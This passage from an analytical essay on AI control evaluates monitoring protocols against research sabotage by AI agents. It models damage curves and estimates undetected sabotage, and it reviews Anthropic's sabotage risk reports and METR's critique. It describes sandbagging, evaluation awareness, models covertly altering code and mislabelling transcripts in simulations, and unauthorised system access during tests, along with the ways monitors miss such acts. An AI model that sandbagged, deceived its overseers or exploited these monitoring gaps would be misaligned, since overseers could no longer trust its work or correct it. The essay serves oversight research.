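| Expected total damage, in researcher-days | 120 | 40 | B |
| Loss of research quality | about 10% | about 40% | A |

Two of A's 60 successes fall on decisive tasks, compared with eight of B's 20.

### Why the ranking changes

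The probability of catastrophe and the count of successes rank the protocols differently because they measure different attacks. A protocol can tightly restrict access to the weights but do little to catch errors in papers. A is five times as safe as B against weight theft, with a 1% probability of catastrophe compared with 5%, but it lets through three times as many subtle attacks, which those probabilities don't show.

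The count and the expected damage both favour B by three to one, because each successful attack wastes the same two researcher-days. B is better at stopping sabotage on ordinary tasks, where it lets through 12 attacks out of 90 and A lets through 58. On the decisive tasks, however, B lets through eight out of ten and A only two. Someone who saw only the total count would miss this difference. The expected damage is 80 researcher-days lower with B, but that figure is right only if the company finds every error before acting on it.

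Research quality reverses the ranking again because the two-day figure covers only redoing a task and leaves out follow-up work based on the wrong result. Suppose an error in a decisive task wastes D researcher-days when that work is included. The total is then 116 + 2D under A and 24 + 8D under B, so A does less damage once D is above about 15. A false result that misdirected three people for a working week would exceed that threshold.

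Research quality is also misleading on its own. A researcher who relies on the company's ordinary results is almost five times as likely to use a spoiled one under A, but someone who saw only the 10% and the 40% might conclude that A stops more sabotage.

The measures can also disagree when nobody has chosen the numbers to make them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulate AI agents that use software tools, and compare rules for deciding which actions deserve extra scrutiny. Each run has 20 actions, and an error does harm between 0 and 1. At the same computing cost, three of the rules each come out best on one measure:

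| Rule for ranking actions | Runs with no error | Runs with a severe error | Average total harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 |
| Severity of an error | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 |
| Chance times severity | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 |

A trivial error lowers the share of error-free runs as much as a disastrous one, so the rule that ignores severity scores better on this measure. The simulated errors are honest ones, and Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of scrutiny works instead of measuring it, so the simulation is weak evidence about real agents. It does show that the choice of measure can decide which rule scores best.

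### Four damage curves

If N attacks succeed, the final harm is f(N), where f is the damage curve. The curve could have several shapes.

Harm is proportional when each success adds the same amount. Sixty unrelated studies that each take two days to redo are an example.

With a threshold, there is little harm until the number of successes reaches Z, and then a lot. A conclusion that rests on many studies can behave this way. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several medical trials, after removing trials that journals had since retracted. The direction of the pooled effect changed in 8.4% and its statistical significance in 16.0%, but in about four-fifths neither changed. Most of these meta-analyses contained only one retracted trial, so one bad study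 usually didn't change the conclusion, but sometimes it did.

Z also depends on how much other evidence there is. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 trials as for one of 20 or more. In one review's comparison of two fertility drugs, removing a single retracted trial out of four turned an unclear result into a small but statistically clear difference. A 2019 guideline had drawn on that review in advising that one type of drug had no benefit over the other.

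A threshold can be very low when two options are nearly tied. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to change which model came first. But picking the wrong one of two nearly equal models may do little harm. A company looking for Z should therefore ask how many errors would lead to a bad decision, not just a different one.

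Harm accelerates when each success makes the others worse. For example, false results might support one another, so that the harm depends on the number of pairs. Ten false results make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the errors roughly quadruples the harm. Bowkis and colleagues describe another way errors can compound. They expect AI agents to start designing their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that tries to improve the score.

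Agents' ordinary mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models did better on a long task when they could see less of their own history, and attributes the improvement to seeing fewer past errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. Both papers describe failures within a single run, so they are only suggestive evidence about errors spread over a year of research.

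Harm levels off when the first few successes cause most of it. If one bug in a shared scoring program has already made 40 papers wrong, a second bug there adds little harm. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme version of this pattern to score AI agents. Its main measure of loss is 1 if a run contains any harmful event and 0 otherwise, so a run with five data leaks scores the same as a run with one.

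Here is what 60 and 20 successes would mean under each curve, if all the tasks were equally important:

| Curve | Harm from N successes | A: 60 successes | B: 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2N researcher-days | 120 | 40 |
| Threshold | An unacceptable outcome if N is at least 30 | Yes | No |
| Accelerating | N(N − 1)/2 pairs of false results | 1,770 | 190 |
| Levelling off | 1 − 0.9^N chance of ruining one shared project | 99.8% | 87.8% |

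B does better under every curve, because extra successes never reduce the harm. The curve changes only the size of the gap, which is ninefold for pairs of false results and barely noticeable for the shared project. The shape of the curve therefore can't be why A does better on research quality; A does better there because the tasks are unequal.

When the number of successful attacks varies by chance, a protocol that lets through fewer on average can still do more harm if harm is not proportional to that number. Suppose one protocol always lets through 22 attacks, and another lets through either none or 40, with equal probability. The second has the lower average, 20. But if each attack produces one false result and harm depends on the number of pairs of false results, the first protocol produces 231 pairs and the second an average of 390.

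### Which measure suits which harm

What the company wants to minimise is expected harm, E[f(N)]. The shape of f determines what it has to measure.

If each success does harm c, then

E[f(N)] = E[cN] = c × E[N]

so the average number of successes is enough, and expected total damage is the right measure.

If the harm is D once N reaches Z and zero below that, then

E[f(N)] = D × P(N ≥ Z)

The company now needs to know the chance of reaching Z, and the average number of successes can be a poor guide to it. Suppose each of the 100 attacks succeeds independently, with a 60% chance under A and a 20% chance under B. If Z is 30, A is almost certain to reach it and B has about a 1% chance. A has three times as many successes as B on average, but about 90 times the expected harm. If Z is 10, both protocols are almost certain to reach it, so their expected harm is nearly the same.

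When the damage curve accelerates, the spread of N matters as well as its average. Expected total damage is still the right measure, but the red team has to estimate the damage from whole campaigns rather than multiply the average damage per attack by the average number of attacks. When the curve levels off within each project, the company can count spoiled projects instead of successful attacks. Twenty errors would then count as 20 if they were spread across twenty projects, but only as 2 if they all fell in two projects.

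When tasks are unequal, let v₁ be the share of research value that depends on the first task and p₁ the chance that sabotage of it succeeds, and so on. The expected loss is

v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

which is the value-weighted loss of research quality. The 100 attacked tasks carry about 50% of the year's value. If successes were unrelated to value, A would lose 60% of that, or about 30% of the year's value, and B would lose 20% of it, or about 10%. The actual losses are about 10% and 40%. The whole reversal comes from where each protocol fails, which an average success rate leaves out.

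These measures are all versions of expected harm with different assumptions. A company that is unsure of the curve can calculate the harm under several curves and check whether the same protocol does best under each. For research sabotage, the unequal value of tasks seems the most important complication, because B is better under every curve in the table and only accounting for task value changes that result.

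### Harm that the company repairs

The figures so far count an error found after a week the same as one that nobody ever finds. Zhang and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes: those that only read information, reversible ones, those whose effects someone can compensate for, and irreversible ones. A research error can move between these classes over time. An error in a draft that nobody has read is easy to reverse. Once other researchers have spent a month building on the draft, the company can correct the result but can't recover the month. If the company has used the result to train or approve a new model, correcting it does not change what that model has already done.

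Yu and colleagues count a harmful event in full even if the agent later recovers, and they note that giving credit for recovery would require a different measure of loss. Their rule is sensible for leaked data, which nobody can take back, but too strict for research, where a company that corrects every error within a week is much better off than one that corrects none.

But correcting a study doesn't by itself correct the work that relied on it. For the trials that Xu and colleagues studied, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months. Of the 847 reviews that had included such trials, 38% came out after a retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of the reviews issued a correction. The retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of some reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from 68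 of these. The retractions had many causes besides fraud, and an AI company might correct its records faster than medical journals do. But if a correction took 21 months, a company that trains a new model every six months would train at least three in that time.

One way to discount repaired harm is to charge each error for what it has cost by the time the company repairs it:

charge = cost of redoing the work + follow-up work wasted so far + losses from decisions that the company can no longer undo

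Suppose an error takes two researcher-days to fix and wastes four researcher-days of follow-up work a month. After six months, the company trains a new model using the faulty result, which causes a further loss equivalent to 500 researcher-days.

| When the company finds the error | Redoing the work | Wasted follow-up | Loss through the new model | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
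| After 5 months | 2 | 20 | 0 | 22 |
| After 7 months | 2 | 28 | 500 | 530 |
| Not within two years | 0 | 96 | 500 | 596 |

An error repaired within a month loses the company about 1% as many researcher-days as one that lasts two years, but 300 such errors a year would still lose it 1,800 researcher-days. Finding the error after seven months saves very little, because the new model already exists by then.

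A flat discount would be inaccurate here. Counting every repaired error as 10% of the full 596 days would give about 60 days, which is ten times too much for an error found after one month and about a ninth of the right amount for one found after seven. If the company doesn't know when it will train the new model, it can multiply the 500 days by the probability that training happens before the repair.

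Repairing errors could also change the choice between A and B. B's 40% loss assumes that nobody finds its eight decisive errors in time. If the company found all eight within a month but missed A's two, B would do better on research quality as well. But a control evaluation should credit a repair only if there is evidence that people would have found the error by then without the red team's help.

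Reversibility also affects whether it is reasonable to judge a system by averages. Christiano's argument in *low stakes alignment* relies on retraining to change a system's behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens. If a flawed study can shape the next model before anyone corrects the agents, a good average over the year offers little reassurance.

### One score or several

The case for a single score is that the company has to choose one protocol. That choice implies a judgment about how much the theft of model weights matters compared with spoiled research, and the company may as well state it. If it reports four measures without saying how it will weigh them, people can cite whichever one supports the protocol they already prefer, such as the count for B or the loss of quality for A.

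A single score may also need less precision than it seems to. Let C be the cost of a successful theft and V the value of the year's research. If the agents attempt both theft and sabotage, the expected losses are

- 0.01C + 0.10V under A
- 0.05C + 0.40V under B

Leaving rework aside, A is better whatever C and V are. The extra 80 researcher-days of rework under A would change this only if 0.04C + 0.30V came to less than 80 researcher-days. That would require a theft to do less than 2,000 researcher-days of harm and the whole year's research to be worth less than about 270. If the company could repair every spoiled study in time, only the rework and the theft would matter, and A would be better as long as a theft did more than 2,000 researcher-days of harm, or about nine people's work for a year. It is hard to believe that stolen weights would do less harm than that.

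Other choices will depend on weightings that nobody can defend, and a single score then hides the disagreement between the measures. It also doesn't show what to fix. A company using B should worry about its decisive tasks and its model weights, but a total loss would not point to either. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, their own rule minimises a weighted score that combines harm, computing and human attention. It is not the best on any of the three measures in the table above, but it comes close on average total harm and needs about 30% fewer human approvals than the best rule on that measure. Because the paper reports these figures separately, a reader who cares mainly about severe errors can see that another rule suits them better.

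Now suppose that someone tunes a protocol to score well on the count. Protocol C lets through only five of the 100 subtle attacks, but all five are on decisive tasks:

| Measure | Protocol A | Protocol C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| Successful subtle attacks | 60 | 5 |
| Damage at two researcher-days each | 120 | 10 |
| Loss of research quality | about 10% | 25% |

A combined score can be misleading. If the company averages the success rate and the loss of quality, A scores 35% and C scores 15%, so C looks much better even though it loses two and a half times as much value. Adding up the actual losses ranks them correctly, with 0.10V for A and 0.25V for C, but only if the decisive tasks are valued properly. At two days per error, C would score better.

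Reporting several measures makes the problem visible, since a protocol with so few successes should not lose so much value. The problem is even clearer in the average loss per success, which is about 0.17% of the year's research under A and 5% under C, roughly 30 times as much. But reporting several measures doesn't help someone who only counts how many each protocol wins, because C wins on two, ties on one and loses on one.

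Yu and colleagues tested a safeguard tuned to an unsuitable measure, the rate of harmful actions. They replayed 984 recorded runs from each of two small language models, in a test where the data an agent reads may contain malicious instructions. If a run contained any harm, they calculated the rate as 1 divided by the number of actions, so one data leak in a run of 20 actions is a rate of only 5%. The safeguard stayed within its limit, but at three of the four settings displayed, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no safeguard: 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%. The safeguard also used less of each run's history than the ones they compared it with, so the measure may not explain the whole difference between them.

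The company should probably base its choice of protocol on one figure, the expected loss of value, and publish the separate measures next to it. It should also set the values used to calculate that figure before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a protocol. This would reveal C's weakness if the company can recognise its decisive tasks. If it can't, neither the single figure nor the separate measures will help, because the company can't calculate the only measure on which C does badly.

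## Estimating harm that may go unseen

All these measures are easier to apply in a test than in real work, where a harmful act is counted only if somebody examines the result and recognises what is wrong with it.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

The number of incidents that a company can expect to record is

recorded incidents = harmful acts × share of work examined × recognition rate

The recognition rate is the probability that a reviewer who examines a harmful act identifies it as harmful. Suppose agents spoil 300 of the year's 10,000 tasks, reviewers examine 20% of the work, and their recognition rate is 10%. They will record about six incidents. To recover the actual total of 300, the company has to divide six by 0.2 and then by 0.1.

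The company knows how much work it examined, but it usually has to guess the recognition rate, and the estimate of spoiled tasks depends heavily on that guess. The same six incidents would imply 50 spoiled tasks if the recognition rate were 60%, but 1,500 if it were 2%.

Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies because some companies recognise more of their harmful acts than others. A company that examines all its work, recognises 60% of harmful acts and records 12 incidents has probably had about 20 such acts. Another that examines all its work, recognises 10% and records six has probably had about 60. The first company records twice as many incidents but has probably had a third as many harmful acts. A company's count can also go up only because its reviewers have improved.

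The gap tends to be smaller for concentrated threats, because people usually notice a catastrophe even if they missed the act that caused it. Nobody has a reason to investigate a research programme that is slightly worse than it could have been. The recognition rate for research may also be low, since *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* reports that auditors have great difficulty telling sabotaged safety research from honest work.

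### The rule of three

If reviewers find no failures, dividing that count by the recognition rate gives zero, whatever the rate is. A company with a clean record therefore needs an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a best guess.

Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

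(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a company needs 3,000 trials without a failure to put a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the company needs about 4,700 trials to reach 0.1%.

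At 95% confidence, a record with no failures can't rule out an average of about three failures over the next equal number of tasks. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or an average of three failures in the next 10,000.

If reviewers recognise only a fraction r of the failures, each trial produces a recorded failure with probability pr. The rule then limits pr instead of p, so

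p ≈ 3/(nr)

If they recognise half the failures, the company needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. The requirement grows quickly at lower rates:

| Recognition rate | Clean trials needed for a limit of 0.1% | Limit on average failures per 10,000 tasks, after 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 2% | 150,000 | 150 |

Suppose 20 successful attacks are enough for an unacceptable outcome. Even if reviewers examine every task, a year in which they find no attacks can't rule out an average of 20 successful attacks a year unless they recognize more than 15% of the attacks they examine.

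The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays constant. Errors by copies of one model are often correlated, so 3,000 trials may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. If they consisted of ten tasks repeated 300 times each, they might provide little more evidence than ten trials would.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as a trial. A red-team test in which every attack fails puts an upper bound on how often attacks could succeed. Finding no sabotage in 3,000 ordinary tasks only bounds how often the agents sabotaged their work during those tasks, and they might start later, when they have more access or more important work.

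### Planted errors

Software engineers can estimate how many faults their reviewers miss by putting known faults into a program and seeing how many the reviewers find, a method called fault seeding. A company can put known faults into research in the same way.

Suppose a set of studies contains 100 planted errors. Reviewers who don't know where the errors are find 40 of them, along with 12 real errors. The estimated recognition rate is 40%. If reviewers find real errors at the same rate, the studies contained about 12 / 0.4 = 30 real errors, and reviewers missed about 18 of them.

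A hundred planted errors are enough to estimate a recognition rate near 40%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 50%. Low rates matter most here, and measuring them takes more planted errors. If reviewers find only two of the hundred, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%, so 12 real errors found could mean anything from 170 to 2,000 in total.

The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose reviewers find 40% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones. If they find 12 real errors, there are about 120 in total, but the company will estimate 30. It will make the same mistake with the rule of three. It will assume that its reviewers recognise 40% of failures, stop after 7,500 clean trials, and claim an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, when the correct limit is 0.4%.

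One reason to expect this bias is that people can plant only the kinds of errors they think of, and reviewers are likely to think of the same kinds. An error added to a finished study may also clash with the rest of it, whereas a saboteur can design the whole study around the error. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured rate too high for ordinary work as well.

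A company can reduce the bias by having a red team produce the flawed studies from the beginning, and by measuring the recognition rate separately for easy and hard errors. An average over both would be misleading if saboteurs used only hard errors. The company also has to remove every planted error afterwards so that the test doesn't damage the research.

Another method, which needs no planted errors, is to have two reviewers check the same studies independently. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds ten, and four are on both lists, then the second reviewer found a third of the first one's errors. The second reviewer's ten errors are therefore about a third of the total, which gives an estimate of 30. This method also tends to underestimate the total, because reviewers with similar training usually notice the same errors and miss the same ones.

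Both methods estimate the total number of errors, including honest mistakes. To find out how much of that total is sabotage, the company still needs an honest baseline, which is difficult to find.

### The smallest fall in quality a test can detect

Agents that withhold effort may leave no errors to find. The company can still compare the average quality of work on two groups of tasks, such as those done by this year's agents and those done by a trusted model. It then has to work out how many tasks to compare.

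Suppose graders score each task from 0 to 100 and the scores have a standard deviation of 20, so that most are within 20 points of the average. With n tasks in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

20 × √(2/n)

The company will treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, which means detecting a real fall four times out of five. For that, the true fall has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. If the true fall is 2 points,

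2 = 2.80 × 20 × √(2/n)

which gives n of about 1,570 tasks in each group. The number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many:

| True fall in average score | Tasks in each group | Years of work in each group, at 10,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 0.03 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 0.16 |
| 1 point | 6,280 | 0.6 |
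| 0.5 points | 25,100 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 points | 628,000 | 63 |

If each spoiled task scores 50 points less than it should, a campaign that spoils 20 tasks lowers the year's average by 0.1 points. The company would need 63 years of work in each group to have a good chance of detecting that drop. Comparing one full year with another can reliably detect a drop of about 0.8 points, or about 160 spoiled tasks. A company that tracks only its average quality will probably miss a smaller campaign.

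A red-team test needs fewer tasks if the same model does each task twice, once honestly and once as a saboteur. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.75, about 390 tasks, each done twice, are enough to detect a 2-point fall.

A test that finds no significant fall is also easy to misread as proof that there is no loss. With 1,570 tasks in each group and identical averages, the 95% interval still extends 1.4 points either way, so the company could say only that the loss is probably below 1.4 points.

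### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Companies already have to judge harm of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 in two documents that share much of their text, the *Sabotage Risk Report* and the company-wide *Risk Report* (2026). Both rate the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". The first of the eight routes to catastrophe they cover is diffuse sandbagging on safety research, where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

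The general case for the rating has four parts:

- People had used Anthropic's earlier models widely, including for fairly important work, and had seen no warning signs of consistently harmful goals. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor in training and ability.
- Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, together with monitoring of early use and outside testing, found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
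- The model had a limited ability to reason without leaving a readable record and to carry out long, complex plans, so monitoring would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

The last part seems weaker for sandbagging than for the other routes. An agent needs a complex plan to run a hidden copy of itself, but not to put less thought into an experiment. A more damaging campaign might require planning, though. Anthropic gives the example of a model that subtly misrepresents research results until the company places too much trust in a safeguard, which the model later exploits.

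Anthropic acknowledges that the first part has limits. A misaligned model might decide that it can't risk being caught, and then do nothing harmful or only things that would go unnoticed for months. Its good record would not be sufficient evidence of good aims. Anthropic considers this scenario very unlikely for current models because it would expect to see some intermediate failures as warning signs first. It also deliberately trained several models to misbehave and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment.

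Anthropic describes the harm from sabotage as an increase in the chance of a later catastrophe, and focuses on sabotage that could raise that chance by half or more. This description fits the reason for worrying about spoiled research, but neither of the general arguments in the February documents converts a measured loss of research quality into such an increase.

### METR's review

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March with access to the unredacted text and other material. It agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

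METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. It thought that evaluation awareness, in which a model notices that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. The same reasoning applies to the two independent reviewers. If a second observer finds things that the first missed, the first observer's recognition rate is below 100%, although METR did not calculate a rate.

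METR (2025) had a related doubt about Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4. METR thought the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

In 2026, METR said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. One strength of evidence from real use is that it doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for reality. But it is much better evidence against theft or open attacks than against sandbagging, because weeks of slightly worse research would not produce a major incident.

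### From "very low" to "low"

In a correction dated 25 June 2026 to its report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". By August it had raised the rating to "low". The August risk report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the report's argument in detail.

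The quantity that the August report tries to limit is the expected total catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent, which is a version of expected total damage. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it considers

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

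In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic's report rates them in words, and Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". So a reader can't check their product or say how much the risk has risen since February.

Monitoring has a larger role in this argument for harms other than sandbagging. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where the company is monitoring, and that the monitors would detect at least one and the company would then respond. If the monitors cover half the work and detect a fifth of the attempts there, each attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, and the chance of detecting at least one of 50 is over 99%. If they detect only one in a thousand of the attempts they cover, that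 chance falls to about 2.5%.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic explicitly leaves diffuse sandbagging out of this argument and concedes that it is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic argues instead that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might still catch it. Mowshowitz agrees that deliberate sandbagging would probably come to light over time and that its effects are probably too small to be a serious problem now. He is less convinced that anyone would catch a model that simply lacks motivation, a problem he thinks already exists to some extent.

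The assurance about sandbagging therefore depends mostly on the harm being small, not on anyone being able to see it. The harm may well be small for current models, but that is a claim about the damage curve, and good monitoring of other threats does little to support it.

The change in the rating does not come from any new measurement of sandbagging either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents and says that its arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it is less certain than before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a further incident in UK AISI's own testing. Although none of these was an attempt to do worse research, they bear on the rating because they weaken the general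 claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved.

### From no observed sabotage to little sabotage

Much of Anthropic's case has the form "if there were serious misalignment, there would have been signs of it, and there have been none". This kind of argument is legitimate, but its strength depends on the probability that the record would be clean even if the agents were sabotaging the work.

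Suppose that each spoiled task has a fixed chance of somebody examining it and recognising it as sabotage. The chance of a clean year is then:

| Spoiled tasks in the year | If each has a 2% chance of discovery | If each has a 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 2,000 | practically zero | 2% |

A year in which reviewers discover no sabotage can be strong evidence against a large campaign but little evidence against a small one. If someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agents are spoiling 300 tasks a year, and each act has a 2% chance of discovery, a clean year should lower that estimate to about 0.03%. This assumes that honest agents never cause a false alarm. If each act has only a 0.2% chance of discovery, the estimate should fall only to about 6%. For a campaign of 20 tasks, it should fall only to about 7%, even with a 2% chance of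 discovery.

The inference starts from the premise that nobody has observed sabotage, which is true only in the sense that nobody has confirmed sabotage of real safety research. In simulations described by Anthropic, frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The situations were artificial and high-stakes, so they show that models can behave this way under some conditions, but not that they do so in ordinary research.

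Somebody must also have examined enough of the work. Anthropic monitors a large part of its internal use, but not all. Mowshowitz points to a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Although these acts were far more conspicuous than a badly chosen experiment, Anthropic did not notice them until it searched its past records, after similar events at OpenAI.

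For diffuse threats, the weakest premise is that reviewers would recognise sabotage when they saw it. Each act can pass for an honest mistake. Anthropic's concession about sandbagging implies that we can't rely much on this premise.

Estimates from tests also assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks people are watching. METR's doubt about evaluation awareness applies here, and more tests would not remove it. If a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, 30,000 clean trials are no better evidence than 3,000. Anthropic replies that less capable models would have failed visibly first, which is reasonable because they should be worse at hiding. But Mowshowitz argues that a model that understands the consequences of being caught might not act until well after it gains the ability to do harm, so failures might not increase gradually enough to give a warning.

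A good record also has to apply to the model now in use. Anthropic says its argument from past models depends on experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable, and can't establish in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument was therefore stronger for Opus 4.6, which closely followed Opus 4.5, than it would be after a large jump in ability. The task matters too, because a model with a clean record in routine programming may never have had a chance to affect an important safety decision.

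These premises are not independent, because the August report relies throughout on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is false, and that a model with such abilities would have a 10% chance of sabotaging research without ever being noticed. The probability of sabotage would then stay above about 0.5% however long the clean record became, unless there were new evidence about the covert abilities themselves.

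## Setting an acceptable damage budget

An upper limit of 30 successful attacks a year is low enough for a company that can accept 50 but too high for one that can accept only 10. A company therefore needs to set a damage budget before it can use an estimate to make a decision.

### What a budget has to specify

"At most 11 successful attacks" is not yet a budget, because people could read it in several ways. A fuller version would be that, if the agents are trying to sabotage the company's safety research, the company is 95% confident that they would spoil an average of no more than 11 tasks a year without anyone correcting the results before other people rely on them. Each part of that sentence affects how much harm the company accepts:

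- The unit is a spoiled task. In researcher-days, 11 spoiled tasks could mean 55 if each costs five days, or more than 6,000 if each error goes unnoticed for two years and affects a new model, as in the earlier example of repair costs.
- The scope is all the company's safety research. If each of five teams had its own budget of 11, the company would be accepting 55.
- The period is a year. A company that relies on three years of research when it approves a new model has accepted 33 spoiled tasks by then.
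- The confidence level is 95%, so the upper limit of the estimate has to be within the budget, not just the best guess.

A budget should also state who bears the harm. The company bears the loss if the agents waste its researchers' time, but if a false result leads it to release a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the budget. Shah and colleagues think society should decide which harms count as severe. Their view applies much more strongly to harm outside the company, so the company may need a separate budget for it.

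### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

One way to set the damage budget is to start with the outcome the company must avoid. Suppose that outcome takes 20 successful attacks (Z = 20), and the company accepts at most a 1% chance of reaching Z in a year. Under the binomial model used earlier, the average number of successes then has to stay below about 11 a year, or 0.11% of 10,000 tasks.

The allowance is well below 20 because the count varies by chance. With an average of 11, the count typically varies by about 3.3 from year to year, so 20 is 2.7 times that amount above the average. If the agents attack 2,000 tasks, the protocol has to stop about 99.45% of the attacks to keep the average at 11. A protocol that stops 99% lets through an average of 20, which is far too many.

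These figures assume that the company knows the success rate exactly. In practice it has only a test result, and the upper limit on the rate has to be below 0.11%. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over 2,000 test tasks gives an upper limit of 0.15%, so a test that small can't show that the protocol is within the budget. Larger tests leave room for a few successes:

| Test tasks | Most successes the red team can have | Best estimate for 10,000 real tasks |
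|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 7 |
| 40,000 | 33 | 8 |

With 10,000 test tasks, the best estimate must be 5 or lower to pass, less than half the allowance of 11. More testing narrows this gap, but raising the permitted estimate from 5 to 8 takes four times as many tasks. A protocol can also pass and still have more than a 1% chance of reaching Z if its true rate is above the upper limit.

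More testing does not remove the doubt about whether the test resembles real work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that real agents would succeed five times as often as the red team did. To keep the overall chance of 20 successful attacks within 1%, the best estimate of the average number of successes has to be below about 2.9, because at five times that rate the average would be 14.5 and the chance of reaching 20 would be 10%. If there is more than a 1% chance that a flaw in the protocol would let through at least 20 attacks, no estimate is low enough, because that chance alone exceeds the limit. Such a flaw is hard to rule out when copies of one model face the same safeguards.

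The strongest objection to working backwards is that nobody knows Z, and the allowance is very sensitive to it:

| Z | Highest average that keeps the chance of reaching Z at 1% | Average as a share of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 200 | 169 | 84% |
| 2,000 | about 1,900 | 95% |

Halving Z from 20 to 10 cuts the budget by almost two-thirds. In Hebbar's two stories about research sabotage, where Z was 10 and 10,000, the budgets would be about 4 and more than 9,000. A budget of 11 therefore mostly reflects somebody's guess about Z and is less precise than it may look.

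The objection about precision is correct, but the method still seems useful because the company has to write down its guess. Someone who thinks 20 is too high can then argue about how the research could fail, which is better than arguing about whether 11 feels small. The company can also deliberately choose a low Z, although that requires larger tests.

### Weighing damage against the value of the work

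An economist would probably start elsewhere. Safeguards cost something, and the company should add them as long as they prevent more damage than they cost. Suppose the three protocols described earlier, which stop 50%, 90% and 99% of 2,000 attacks, cost 100, 600 and 2,000 researcher-days a year to run:

| Attacks stopped | Cost of safeguards | Total cost if each success does 5 days' damage | Total cost if each success does 50 days' damage |
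|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| 90% | 600 | 1,600 | 10,600 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 2,100 | 3,000 |

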